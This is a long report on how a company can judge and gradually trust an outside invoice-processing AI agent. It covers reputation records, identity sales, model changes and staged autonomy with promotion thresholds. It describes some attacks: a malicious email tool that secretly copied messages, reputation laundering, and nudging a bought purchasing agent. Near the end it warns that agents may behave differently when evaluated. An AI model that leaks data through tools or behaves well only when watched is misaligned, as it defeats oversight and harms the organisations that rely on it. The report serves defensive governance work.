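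They advise against relying on popularity because download figures "can be artificially inflated", and report that many malicious skills had significant download counts before their removal. They don't say how much of those counts was false or how common inflation is, so the only evidence of inflation on ClawHub here is a warning from people who watched the marketplace, not a measurement. Even real downloads would be weak evidence, because they show only that somebody fetched the skill, not that it worked or that the person kept it.

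A download count can remain on a listing after its original owner has left. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace listings led to seven abandoned projects that a stranger could have taken over by registering the old account name. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads, and a buyer who trusted that number after a takeover would be relying on the previous owner's reputation. They kept the names reserved and warned the marketplaces.

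### False records, easy tasks and missing failures

Even with every false record removed, a public record can still mislead if the tasks were much easier than the buyer's or if failures are missing.

Reputation laundering relies on true records of easy tasks, as in Xia and Wang's note-taking attack. An honest vendor's record can be misleading in the same way if its first customers happen to have tidy invoices.

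Missing failures can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose the first firm's employees recorded every success but only some of the failures:

true success rate = successes / (successes + recorded failures / share of failures recorded)

If the 20 recorded failures were half of the total, there were really 40, and the agent's success rate was 96%. If they were a fifth, there were 100, and the rate was 91%. Failures can go uncounted without anyone lying, because correcting a wrong match without recording it has the same effect on the count as hiding it.

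Vendors can also choose which customers to mention. Suppose an agent's average success rate is 94% and its rate varies between customers with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest rate among 20 customers would then be nearly 98% on average. A vendor that showed only that customer's record would mislead buyers with accurate figures. Whitewashing also hides failures, because they stay with the identity that the owner abandoned.

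Each of the usual remedies helps with only some of these faults.

| Remedy | False records | True records of easy tasks | Missing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of payment | Makes them more expensive | No effect | Can reveal paid tasks that nobody reported on |
| Verified outcomes | Prevents them if the verifier is independent | No effect | Helps only if someone verifies every task |
| Weighting raters | Helps if the weights start from raters the reader knows | Little effect | Helps if raters who report everything count for more |

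Proof of payment is a weaker defence than it seems, because an owner can pay its own agent from another address and lose only the fees. If a marketplace kept 10% of each payment, 1,000 false reviews, each backed by a $1 payment, would cost about $100 instead of $2.70. That would deter casual cheating on cheap tasks, but not an owner who hoped to win a contract worth thousands.

Independent verification makes success harder to fake, because someone with no interest in the result checks the claim. But the owner can still choose which tasks to submit. ERC-8004's unfinished validation registry would have this weakness if agents requested checks only on their best work.

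An agent can earn a high success count on easy tasks, so its record should describe the tasks well enough for buyers to compare them with their own. A record of 980 successes would be much more useful to the manufacturer if it showed how many invoices were scans, how many lacked an order number and whether anyone had removed the difficult ones first.

To account for missing failures, the record needs to include the number of tasks the agent started. If a register made an entry at the start of each task, readers could see when a result was missing and work out the best and worst cases. The manufacturer can get the same information by asking the first firm how many invoices it gave the agent in total. If the answer is 1,000, no results are missing. If it is 1,100, 100 results are missing, and the agent's success rate at that firm could have been anywhere from 89% to 98%.

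## What happens to earned trust when the agent or its setting changes?

Even an honest and complete record only describes an agent as it was when it did the work. If the vendor replaced the invoice agent's model last week, the 980 successes belong to the old version, even though the name and listing haven't changed.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists parts of an agent that can change after an organisation has authorised it, including its model, instructions, tools, memory and learned skills. An agent's record can also go out of date when only its setting changes, for example when a connected system becomes unreliable or the organisation decides to take fewer risks.

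### What can change under the same name

When a vendor replaces an agent's model, it usually loads the same instructions and memory onto the new one and expects the same behaviour. Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), using 5,760 runs with three openly available models from different families. They asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a decision to make, and then pushed back on its answer. A separate model judged the results. They counted a difference between two models as a real change only if it exceeded the difference between two sessions with the same model.

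Some replacements changed behaviour significantly and others didn't. Every model said it would follow the policy, but their behaviour under pressure differed. The shared instructions and memory greatly improved one model's compliance and had almost no effect on the other two. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on the agent's own answers to judge whether a replacement is safe, and one harmless replacement is little evidence that the next will be harmless. The study measured compliance in written scenarios, not accuracy at a job. An upgrade within one model family may also change behaviour less.

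Memory can alter an agent even when the model and instructions stay fixed. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's instructions from careful to quick and decisive, let it build up memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original instructions. A model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the quick, decisive style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change and fell to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The test was small, with five tasks and one model family, and the memories might have had the same effect on an agent whose instructions had never changed. Either way, a vendor that wants to return an agent to an earlier state needs to restore its memory as well as its instructions.

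Small edits to the instructions can matter as much, as the mix-up between "and" and "or" in the skill showed. A tool update can change what the agent reads or where its output goes.

Giving the agent wider permissions does not change its accuracy. If the manufacturer also let it release payments, the 980 successes would still be evidence of how well it proposes matches, but not of how well it releases payments.

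A policy change can turn old successes into failures. Suppose the first firm accepted price differences of up to 2%, and 50 of the 980 successes had differences between 1% and 2%. Under a 1% limit, only 930 would count as successes. The manufacturer could recalculate this if the record included the price differences, but not if it gave only the total number of successes.

### SCAFFOLD's rule for old evidence

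In *SCAFFOLD*, Cho and Gupta (2026) propose a rule for deciding which old evidence still counts after a change. They call this evidence transport, because it carries a result from the setting that produced it to another. An old result supports a claim only if it supported that claim originally and every condition it depended on still holds. If nobody knows whether a condition holds, the result is unresolved and doesn't count.

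An out-of-date test may no longer count in the agent's favour, but if the agent failed it, the organisation still has to consider whether that is a reason to refuse. Otherwise a vendor could hide failures by declaring them out of date.

Cho and Gupta's first example is a skill that issues refunds. Its tests covered refunds of up to $100 in one region, where no supervisor had to approve them. The skill then receives a request for $150 in another region, where a supervisor must approve the refund.

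| Old evidence | Does it count for the new request? |
|---|---|
| The skill sends requests in the right format | Yes, if the payment interface still works the same way |
| It handled refunds of up to $100 correctly | No, because the amount is larger |
| It needed no approval | No, because the new policy requires approval |
| An earlier refund settled correctly | Unresolved, because the region is different |

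The skill's code hasn't changed, so a system that checked only the code and the old test results would allow the refund. Under SCAFFOLD, the request goes to a supervisor, and the organisation refuses it if the supervisor can't approve it. Cho and Gupta acknowledge that any good system for checking policy versions would also stop the request.

The method might save work in their other example, where an invoice agent has passed 12 checks, three each on access rights, reading documents, calculating tax and keeping an audit log. A new version of the tax software then rounds amounts differently. If only the tax checks depended on the old rounding, the organisation can keep the other nine results and repeat only the three tax checks.

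If each check takes k hours and mapping the dependencies takes h hours, a full retest of 12 checks takes 12k hours and a selective retest of three takes 3k + h. The selective retest is faster if h is less than 9k. At two hours a check, the full retest takes 24 hours. If mapping the dependencies takes 20 hours, the selective retest takes 26 hours, two more than the full retest. But if the map needs only an hour's revision at the next such change, the selective retest then takes seven hours, 17 fewer than the full retest.

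The method's main weakness is that it fails when the map omits a dependency. Cho and Gupta describe a backup test that checks whether a file exists and is intact, but not whether anyone can restore data from it. After a database upgrade, both listed conditions still hold, so the method accepts the old result even though the backup no longer works. In the invoice example, the new rounding might also affect the audit log in a way nobody had written down. A final test of the whole process could catch some of these errors, but it would reduce the saving.

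Cho and Gupta proposed SCAFFOLD but ran no experiments. They note that software engineers' existing methods for choosing which tests to repeat after a change might select the same three checks.

The rule would give the outside record no weight. A bare count of 980 successes doesn't include the model version, the matching rules or the tools, so the manufacturer can't confirm that any of them are the same, and every result would be unresolved. The discounting methods would still give the record some weight. They seem better suited to differences of degree, such as a somewhat harder mix of invoices, while SCAFFOLD seems better suited to conditions that either hold or don't, such as whether a payment needs approval.

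### Retesting, resetting and forgetting

Repeating every test after a change is the simplest response, and the safest if the tests are good, but it can be slow. If the vendor updates the agent weekly, the manufacturer's two-week trial for a 1% failure rate would never finish. Replaying old invoices in a test system would be much quicker.

An organisation can also reset the record to zero at each new version, or use the forgetting factor λ, which reduces the weight of old results a little with every new result. Suppose an update lowers the invoice agent's success rate from 98% to 80%. The table gives the success rate estimated with the beta formula, assuming that the new results match the 80% average exactly. The last column multiplies the 1,000 old results by 0.02 once, at the update.

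| Tasks since the update | All results at full weight | Forgetting, λ = 0.99 | Reset to zero | Old results cut to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 600 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If results from before an update keep their full weight, the trust estimate still misses most of a drop in the agent's performance after a month. If old results gradually lose weight, the estimate reflects two-thirds of the drop after about 100 tasks, or five days. Resetting the estimate makes it accurate within a few days, but it starts from complete uncertainty, even if the update only corrected a spelling mistake.

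Forgetting does much better with a slow change. Suppose the agent's success rate falls steadily from 98% to 80% over six months because suppliers change their invoice layouts. At the end, the full count gives 0.91 and forgetting gives 0.80. Forgetting is more accurate because, with λ at 0.99, the average result in the record is only about 99 tasks old, and the success rate falls by just half a percentage point in that time. A reset at each new version wouldn't help, because there was no new version.

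Both methods have other drawbacks. Forgetting depends on the number of tasks, not time, so an agent that nobody has used for six months keeps its old estimate. Frequent resets prevent a long record from forming. If the vendor updates every two weeks, each version processes about 300 invoices, and even a perfect run can't rule out failure rates below 1%. Resets also make whitewashing easier, because a vendor could erase a bad record by releasing a trivial update.

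The manufacturer could reasonably combine these methods by storing results in order, each with the version that produced it. It could then discount old successes sharply when it learns of a relevant change and slowly between changes, and keep serious failures on file until the vendor shows that it has fixed the cause.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, a software package that let agents send email, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The package was an MCP server, a program that gives an agent access to a tool through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly.

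Accounts differ on how long the package had been harmless. Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes harmful, and gives a figure of 1,500 downloads a week. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the harmful version on 17 September, and that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. At Koi's weekly rate, that many downloads would take little more than a week, which fits the shorter history better. Koi, which sells protection against such attacks, also estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, but it based this on a guess that 20% of weekly downloads were in active use.

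Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the harmful release. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, followed on 26 September and confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. The developer deleted the package from the public library, but this didn't remove copies already installed.

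A success count would not have revealed the theft, because the emails still reached their recipients. If the invoice agent had used this package to write to suppliers, its record could have stayed at 98% while a stranger read the correspondence. The package's own history was also a poor guide. With a flat prior, 15 harmless versions out of 15 give a 94% chance that the next will be harmless, but that formula requires a fixed chance of harm at each release, and this developer could choose when to add the line.

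Other checks would have been more likely to work. Postmark, the email company whose name the package used, had never published it, so a buyer who asked the company would have learned that it was an imitation. Someone who compared version 1.0.16 with the previous version would have found a single new line. A rule that let the agent send emails, including blind copies, only to approved addresses would have blocked the theft even if nobody had noticed the update.

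### Signed versions and agent names

To connect a record with the agent that earned it, a buyer needs a reliable way to identify both. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, service address, model or software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. If the identity is only a name or a blockchain address, most of these can change while the identity stays the same.

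A publisher can sign each version of a package, which lets the manufacturer check that it has the same files the first firm used. But the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the harmful version too. With a remote service, the manufacturer would also need something like hardware attestation to know which version is running.

Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, promotes the Agent Name Service (ANS), which would base agents' identities on internet domain names. He imagines a supplier that buys a purchasing agent used by its customers, keeps the software and domain name, and nudges the agent to recommend the supplier's products. He claims ANS lets a business verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether its owner or software has changed.

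Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to ANS, so his company would benefit if agents needed domain names. His article does not test these claims. A check on the software would catch the nudge only if the registered version covered the instructions and data that steer the recommendations. The ownership check could miss the sale if the supplier bought the company that operates the agent, because the registered operator might stay the same.

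### When someone sells an agent's identity

The buyer of an ERC-8004 identity takes over all its ratings, because the later draft of *ERC-8004* stores feedback under the agent's number, which stays the same after a sale. The transfer does clear the address that receives the agent's payments, as Xiong and colleagues note, so the sale redirects the agent's income.

This creates a cheap way to avoid the low trust that newcomers face. In the earlier whitewashing example, returning under a new name cost a provider about $2,100 in lost income. The provider could avoid that loss by buying an established identity for less. An owner can also change what the ratings refer to without selling the identity, by pointing it at a new registration file and so at a completely different agent.

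Transfers are public, so a careful reader can separate the ratings from before and after a sale. The register's summary function doesn't do this, because it filters by rater and tag but not by date. A transfer isn't necessarily suspicious. Xiong and colleagues found one account linked to the Nookplot platform that had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses, apparently because it registers identities and distributes them to others.

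Control of an agent can change while its ownership record in ERC-8004 stays the same. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* lets an agent's identity follow another token, such as one that represents a project, and whoever buys that token gains control of the agent. Someone who checks only the ERC-8004 record would miss the sale.

*ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a register in which agents vouch for one another under names from the Ethereum Name Service. Anyone who takes over a name, including by registering it after it lapses, inherits the trust others placed in it. Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes work expire after at most 90 days, and that agents watch for changes of control and reconsider their trust when one occurs. Someone who buys a name could still exploit an inherited endorsement for up to 90 days, long enough for about 1,800 of the manufacturer's invoices.

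RNWY, an agent registration service, instead ties each identity to a token that nobody can transfer, so a new operator has to register a new agent with no reputation. This prevents the open sale of an identity, but the old operator could still hand over the password-like key that controls its blockchain address. The rule also disadvantages an honest buyer that keeps the same software, staff and customers, because the agent's old results would still be fairly good evidence of its accuracy.

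*Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes an agent's protocol identity, its entry in a register, from its economic identity, and points out that ERC-8004 provides only the protocol identity. The register therefore doesn't show who now profits from the agent.

### Holding back authority after a change

When an agent changes, an organisation can reduce what the agent may do until new evidence arrives, rather than trusting it fully or switching it off. Shajari proposes a control system that does this automatically. A person sets the maximum authority an agent can have. Within that limit, the system works out how much authority the evidence justifies, counting only evidence that is still valid and applies to present conditions. Authority shrinks when a change undermines the evidence and grows again when new tests replace that evidence.

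Suppose the manufacturer lets the invoice agent release up to $10,000 a day, and the vendor then replaces the model. The agent could go back to proposing matches for a clerk to approve. If only the tax software had changed, the manufacturer could hold back payments that involve tax until the three tax checks passed, and let other payments continue. A map of dependencies like SCAFFOLD's would be most useful here, because it would show which powers to suspend.

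Actions already under way also need to be rechecked when trust in the agent changes. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent gets approval for an order, which then waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits it, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. The system numbers each state of the agent's authority, so the order carries number 41 while the current number is 42. A checkpoint just before the trade rejects the old number, and the order needs fresh approval. The manufacturer would need the same protection for a payment that the agent approved at noon and the bank will send at midnight.

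Shajari tested the design only with software scenarios in simulated trading. The tests are evidence that the program follows its rules in that setting, but not that the rules would prevent losses in a real company. The numbering also has no effect if the agent can reach the bank without going through the checkpoint.

Holding back authority creates more review work. If the manufacturer repeated its three-day trial of 59 invoices after every weekly update, the agent would be under full review for three days in every seven. The manufacturer might prefer to agree with the vendor on monthly updates, except for urgent security fixes.

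The manufacturer also has to find out that something has changed, which is difficult when a provider can replace the model behind a remote service without telling anyone. One precaution is to give the agent 50 old invoices every week and investigate if it gets four or more wrong. This test would catch a drop in its success rate from 98% to 80% more than 99% of the time, and would raise about one false alarm a year. But it would usually miss a drop from 98% to 96%, and it would also miss an update like the one to postmark-mcp, which left the agent's visible work unchanged.

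## How a new agent is started on low trust and promoted

A new outside agent is much like one whose model the vendor has just replaced, except that it has no earlier local record to recover. The manufacturer can start it on a few harmless actions and allow more as local results come in. An autonomy level is a defined set of actions an agent may take without approval. Promotion moves the agent to a level with more of these actions, and demotion moves it back.

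### Five stages for the invoice agent

In an observation stage, the agent gets copies of live invoices and records the matches it would have made, while clerks do the work as before. The comparison is good evidence because the clerks choose their matches without seeing the agent's. Someone only has to check the invoices where they disagree, and some of those will be the clerks' mistakes. The agent can't cause a wrong payment at this stage, but it can leak whatever it reads.

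When the agent moves on to drafting, the clerk sees its match on screen and enters either that match or a different one. The manufacturer learns how often clerks correct the drafts and whether the drafts save time. It can now lose money if a clerk accepts a wrong match.

Under an approval rule, the agent enters a match in the accounting system after the clerk approves it. This tests whether the agent enters matches correctly, which drafting can't test. For example, an agent can propose the right match and then enter it twice after a lost connection. The rule also requires giving the agent permission to change records, so the agent could damage them.

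With sampled checks, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and a clerk examines a random share of its work afterwards. The manufacturer can then see for the first time how the agent performs without prior approval. An agent that acts freely under audit is reviewed only periodically, so the manufacturer learns of mistakes late, and the possible loss depends on the agent's spending cap and the time between audits.

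The table compares two agents, one that is right 98% of the time and one that is right 80%. It assumes a clerk takes three minutes to check a match and catches 90% of the wrong ones. It leaves out the fixed rules that could check most invoices automatically.

| Stage | Checking time a month | Wrong matches left, 98% agent | Wrong matches left, 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 1 to 6 hours, for disagreements | 0 | 0 |
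| Draft only | 30 hours | 1 | 12 |
| Act with approval | 30 hours | 1 | 12 |
| Act with one check in ten | 3 hours | 11 | 109 |
| Act freely under audit | None before the audit | 12 | 120 |

The promotion from approval to sampled checks brings most of the saving and most of the risk. It saves 27 hours of checking a month and lets through about ten more wrong matches from the better agent. This is worthwhile if a wrong match takes less than about 2.8 hours to correct, or less than about 17 minutes for the weaker agent. The manufacturer therefore needs its best evidence for this promotion and can accept weaker evidence for the earlier ones.

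### Published rules for promotion and demotion

Several published designs require a person to approve each promotion but let software demote an agent without approval. This makes sense when a wrong promotion can cause a large loss and a wrong demotion mainly takes up clerks' time. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) adds that the person should see exactly what the promotion would change.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives each of an agent's skills its own level of autonomy. The agent first watches people work and produces nothing. It then drafts in isolation, later proposes outputs for approval, and finally acts under continuous monitoring. To start drafting, it needs only a person's permission. Each later promotion also requires that people have corrected a small enough share of its recent outputs, and a smaller share than three windows earlier. A window is a fixed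 number of consecutive outputs. If outputs are also scored automatically for quality, enough of them must pass. Software demotes the skill when corrections become too frequent or the work looks too unfamiliar.

Taken literally, the requirement to improve would hold back the best agents. An agent that never needs correcting can't lower its correction rate, so it could never be promoted. An agent with a steady correction rate of 2% would meet the requirement only by luck, about 35% of the time if each window covers 50 outputs. The manufacturer could drop this requirement and keep the limit on corrections.

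*The Agentic Company OS* also sets levels by skill, in what it calls a trust gradient. At the four levels, from lowest to highest, an agent drafts work, acts with approval, acts with sampled checks, and acts freely under audit. A sales agent might assess leads without supervision while only drafting contract terms. Legal commitments and large refunds need approval whatever the agent's level. Software outside the agent checks the level before each action, because a manipulated agent might ignore a rule in its instructions. Only a person can raise a level, but the paper does not specify what results should justify a promotion.

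*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a shorter ladder for medicine. A system first flags possible problems, then makes recommendations that people review, and may finally take part directly in a few defined tasks under supervision. The ladder has no unsupervised level. An organisation can likewise decide in advance that some work will always need approval, however good the agent's record becomes.

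Amazon's cloud division, AWS, relies more on a score. In its *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, every agent starts at the lowest of four tiers, whatever its test results. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency over its last 50 actions. To reach the top tier, an agent must score at least 96 throughout that window. Accuracy has a weight of only 25%, so an agent with perfect marks on the other four measures could get there with an accuracy of 84%. AWS sets a separate minimum for the safety score, which operators' rejections can affect, but describes none for accuracy, so the manufacturer would want to add one.

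None of these four designs comes with a test of whether its rules promote good agents and hold back bad ones. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot, but it didn't test promotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and the average score given by a second model rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the agent received structured guidance on an expert's methods. *The Agentic Company OS* is a position paper, Zabolotnii and colleagues leave validation to later work, and AWS reports no results. Other designs may also lack such a test. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which proposes stages for agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis, notes that nobody has published a study in which such an agent works on live events while its output is withheld.

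### Official guidance on gradual adoption

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is joint advice from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends starting an agent on clearly defined, low-risk tasks, widening its access in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or reduce that access. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

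In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent similar to the manufacturer's broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. A long record of correct work wouldn't prevent this. The manufacturer would do better to give its agent only the access needed at its current stage, and to review that access at each promotion.

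The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would bar the invoice agent from releasing any payments, however well it matched invoices. The agencies give no success rates or task counts for promotion. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work that people and agents share, also gives none and leaves thresholds to each field. It does list useful evidence, including how often people override the agent and whether its performance stays stable across shifts and teams.

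### Testing one set of thresholds

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) gives numerical thresholds for promoting agents that help to release software. An agent needs 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations before it may propose actions for approval. It needs 90% agreement with its approvers over 50 actions before it may act within narrow limits. It needs a 95% success rate over 100 deployments, with no policy violations, before it may act freely, subject to an audit and an emergency stop.

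For each threshold, the table shows the lowest passing result, the lower end of that result's 95% Wilson interval, and the chance that agents with different true success rates would pass.

| Threshold | Lowest passing result | Lower bound | 80% agent passes | 90% agent passes | 98% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% over 30 | 26 of 30 | 0.70 | 26% | 82% | Over 99% |
| 90% over 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.79 | 5% | 62% | Over 99% |
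| 95% over 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.89 | Under 0.1% | 6% | 98% |

An agent that just meets the 85% threshold could plausibly be wrong three times in ten. That is acceptable because its next stage still requires approval for every action. The 95% threshold matters more, but an agent that just meets it could plausibly be wrong one time in nine. An agent with no policy violations in 100 deployments could also plausibly have a violation rate of up to 3%.

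Together, the three thresholds separate good agents from mediocre ones fairly well. An agent that is right 90% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing all three, while one that is right 98% of the time has a 98% chance. Requiring the lower bound itself to reach 85%, 90% and 95% would be stricter, but with so few tasks an agent would need 180 successes in a row, which even the 98% agent would achieve less than 3% of the time. A longer final stage works better, because 294 successes in 300 invoices, or about two weeks' work, give a lower bound of 95.7%.

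These calculations assume that every success is genuine. In the approval stage, Baqar and colleagues measure how often the agent agrees with the people who approve its actions, so an approver who accepts everything would give the agent an agreement rate of 100%.

Baqar and colleagues' case study is weak evidence that the thresholds work. The agent moved up on a schedule, with two weeks of recommendations, two of approvals and four of limited action, and never reached the highest level. They describe the results as "anonymized/simulated" and give two different figures for how often people overrode the agent, 12.6% in their table and 14.3% in the text. If either rate applied during the approval weeks, the agent fell short of the 90% agreement it needed for promotion.

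### TRAP, a policy that withdraws authority at once

A rule for demotion also has to settle how quickly to react. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy called TRAP, which grants authority slowly and withdraws it immediately. At each step, it combines three estimates between 0 and 1:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

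Each of the six authority levels corresponds to a range of readiness scores. An agent rises one level after three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the top of its current range. If its score falls by more than 0.10 in a single step, the agent immediately drops to the level that matches its new score.

Shihab and colleagues generated 100 artificial histories of 100 steps each. At step 40, trust and stability fell sharply and risk rose. The agent began to recover from step 60. They ran TRAP and four other policies on the same histories. A static policy never changed the agent's level. One policy applied TRAP's rule to trust alone, and another applied it to risk alone. A symmetric policy required three readings in a row for demotion as well as for promotion.

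| Policy | Steps before it cut authority | Steps into recovery before it restored any | Share of those later promotions made with trust below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Never | Never | – |
| Trust only | 0 | 15.1 | 50.5% |
| Risk only | 0 | 2.3 | 79.5% |
| Symmetric | 2 | 17.1 | 48.0% |
| TRAP | 0 | 10.7 | 55.5% |

TRAP reacted to the drop two steps sooner than the symmetric policy and began restoring authority about six steps sooner. The faster recovery came from about a third of the histories, and TRAP made more of its promotions while trust was still low. The risk-only policy restored authority fastest, but it made 24% of its promotions during the agent's degraded period.

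TRAP did much worse when the same decline happened gradually. After a sudden drop, it left the agent with more authority than its readiness justified for 0.8 steps out of the 20 degraded steps. When the decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, this rose to between 15.9 and 18.9 steps. The symmetric policy's figure was about 10 steps in every case.

TRAP reacts to how fast an agent's readiness falls, not how low it is. An agent whose readiness drops from 0.70 to 0.40 in one step loses two levels, but an agent that makes the same drop in six steps of 0.05 keeps its original level. An invoice agent that slowly gets worse as suppliers change their layouts could therefore keep all its authority. Shihab and colleagues suggest also demoting an agent whose readiness stays too low, but they haven't tested this rule. Their simulation involved no real agent, and its levels carried no actual permissions.

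### Building confidence from limited operation

Demotion limits the damage after a failure. For rare and serious failures, such as a duplicate payment, the manufacturer also has to decide how far to extend the agent's work while nothing has gone wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to introduce a new type of system that keeps the risk acceptable while evidence of safe operation accumulates to justify wider use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises the method as tying each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance that the system will run without failure for a limited period ahead.

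Strigini (2025) illustrates why caution is necessary. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a mishap at one in ten million per mission. An assessor is 90% sure the analysis is right and thinks the chance could be one in 100 if it is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from doubt about the analysis. Safe operation reduces that doubt. A system with a one in 100 chance would very probably have a mishap within 500 missions, so after 500 missions without one, the overall chance falls to about one in 135,000.

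An assessor rarely knows how bad the system would be if the analysis were wrong. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which deals with this by using the prior beliefs that give the worst result among all those that fit what the assessor can justify.

Suppose the manufacturer is confident to degree c that its setup can never pay an invoice twice. If it is wrong, each invoice has an unknown chance x of causing a duplicate. After n invoices without one, the chance of at least one duplicate in the next m is:

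(1 − c) × (1 − x)^n × [1 − (1 − x)^m] / [c + (1 − c) × (1 − x)^n]

The cautious answer uses the x that makes this largest. If c is 90%, the results depend only on how long the clean record is compared with the next stage.

| Clean record so far | Largest chance of a duplicate in the next stage |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| As long as the next stage | 2.6% |
| Twice as long | 1.6% |
| Ten times as long | 0.4% |

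The manufacturer could therefore let the agent handle 600 invoices, then another 600, then 1,200, then 2,400, so that each stage after the first has as many invoices as the clean record before it. The chance of a duplicate would be at most 2.6% in each of these later stages, provided that someone would notice a duplicate if it occurred.

Much of this reassurance depends on the initial confidence. If c were 50%, the largest chance in the next stage would be 17% instead of 2.6%. So the manufacturer needs a good reason for its 90% confidence, such as tests of the accounting rule that blocks a second payment. Strigini also recommends "backup claims", which would still hold if the main argument failed. For example, if the manufacturer could show that even a faulty agent would cause a duplicate only once in 10,000 invoices, doubt about the main argument would matter much less.

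### Where an outside record can shorten a stage

Evidence from another setting can replace some local evidence in a calculation of this kind. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. They want to be confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving situations. They assume 80% confidence that its failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

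After 200 summer situations without a failure, confidence is at least 84.4% with no winter record, and at least 89.9% with 1,000 winter situations that were also without a failure. Those 1,000 situations raise confidence only about as much as 120 more summer ones would. A longer winter record would add less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

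If the same ratio held for invoices, 1,000 clean results elsewhere would save the manufacturer about six days of local work. The invoice agent's record includes 20 failures, so it isn't clean for matching, although it might be for duplicate payments. With the earlier weight of 0.02, the record would count as 20 local tasks and save about a day. Either way, the manufacturer would have to assume that its own invoices are no harder than the first firm's, which is hard to defend if it receives scans in two currencies.

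The outside record is most useful in the early stages. A good record with similar invoices could justify a very short observation period, since clerks still see every match in the drafting stage that follows. The record shouldn't shorten the approval stage, because that stage tests whether the agent works properly with the manufacturer's own accounting system, and the promotion from there to sampled checks lets through most of the additional errors.

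The manufacturer should also find out how the first firm used the agent. If a clerk there approved every match, the 980 successes are evidence of how well the agent drafts under supervision. Shajari similarly distinguishes competence at analysis from fitness to act alone. In Shajari's view, success in a test system may justify small, closely monitored and preferably reversible actions in the real one, but not the agent's full authority.

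### Easy tasks, changed behaviour and tired reviewers

Probation tasks may be too easy to show how an agent handles difficult ones. Suppose the agent is right on 99% of the 570 monthly invoices that have an order number but only 60% of the 30 that don't, which fixed rules can't check. Its overall success rate is 97%, so it would pass the threshold of 95 in 100 more than nine times in ten. Invoices without an order number therefore need their own autonomy level. It would take two months for 59 of them to arrive, so the manufacturer would probably have to test the agent on old ones as well.

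A long clean record on easy tasks can even be a bad sign. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when a cautious assessor suspects that test results are correlated, further clean results can eventually reduce confidence in the software, because a very long clean run may mean only that the tests are all alike. This doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults, but few people would assume that about an agent.

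The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may also behave differently when it is being evaluated. An agent in a test system might recognise invented supplier names or notice that no payments ever go out. It has fewer clues when it is observed on live invoices, and none in advance when invoices are checked at random afterwards. AWS mixes artificial cases with known answers into a small share of real traffic. The manufacturer could also have a clerk review some invoices that were originally left unchecked. If the agent got 59 of 60 checked invoices right but only 51 of 60 originally unchecked ones, the manufacturer would have good reason to return it to the approval stage.

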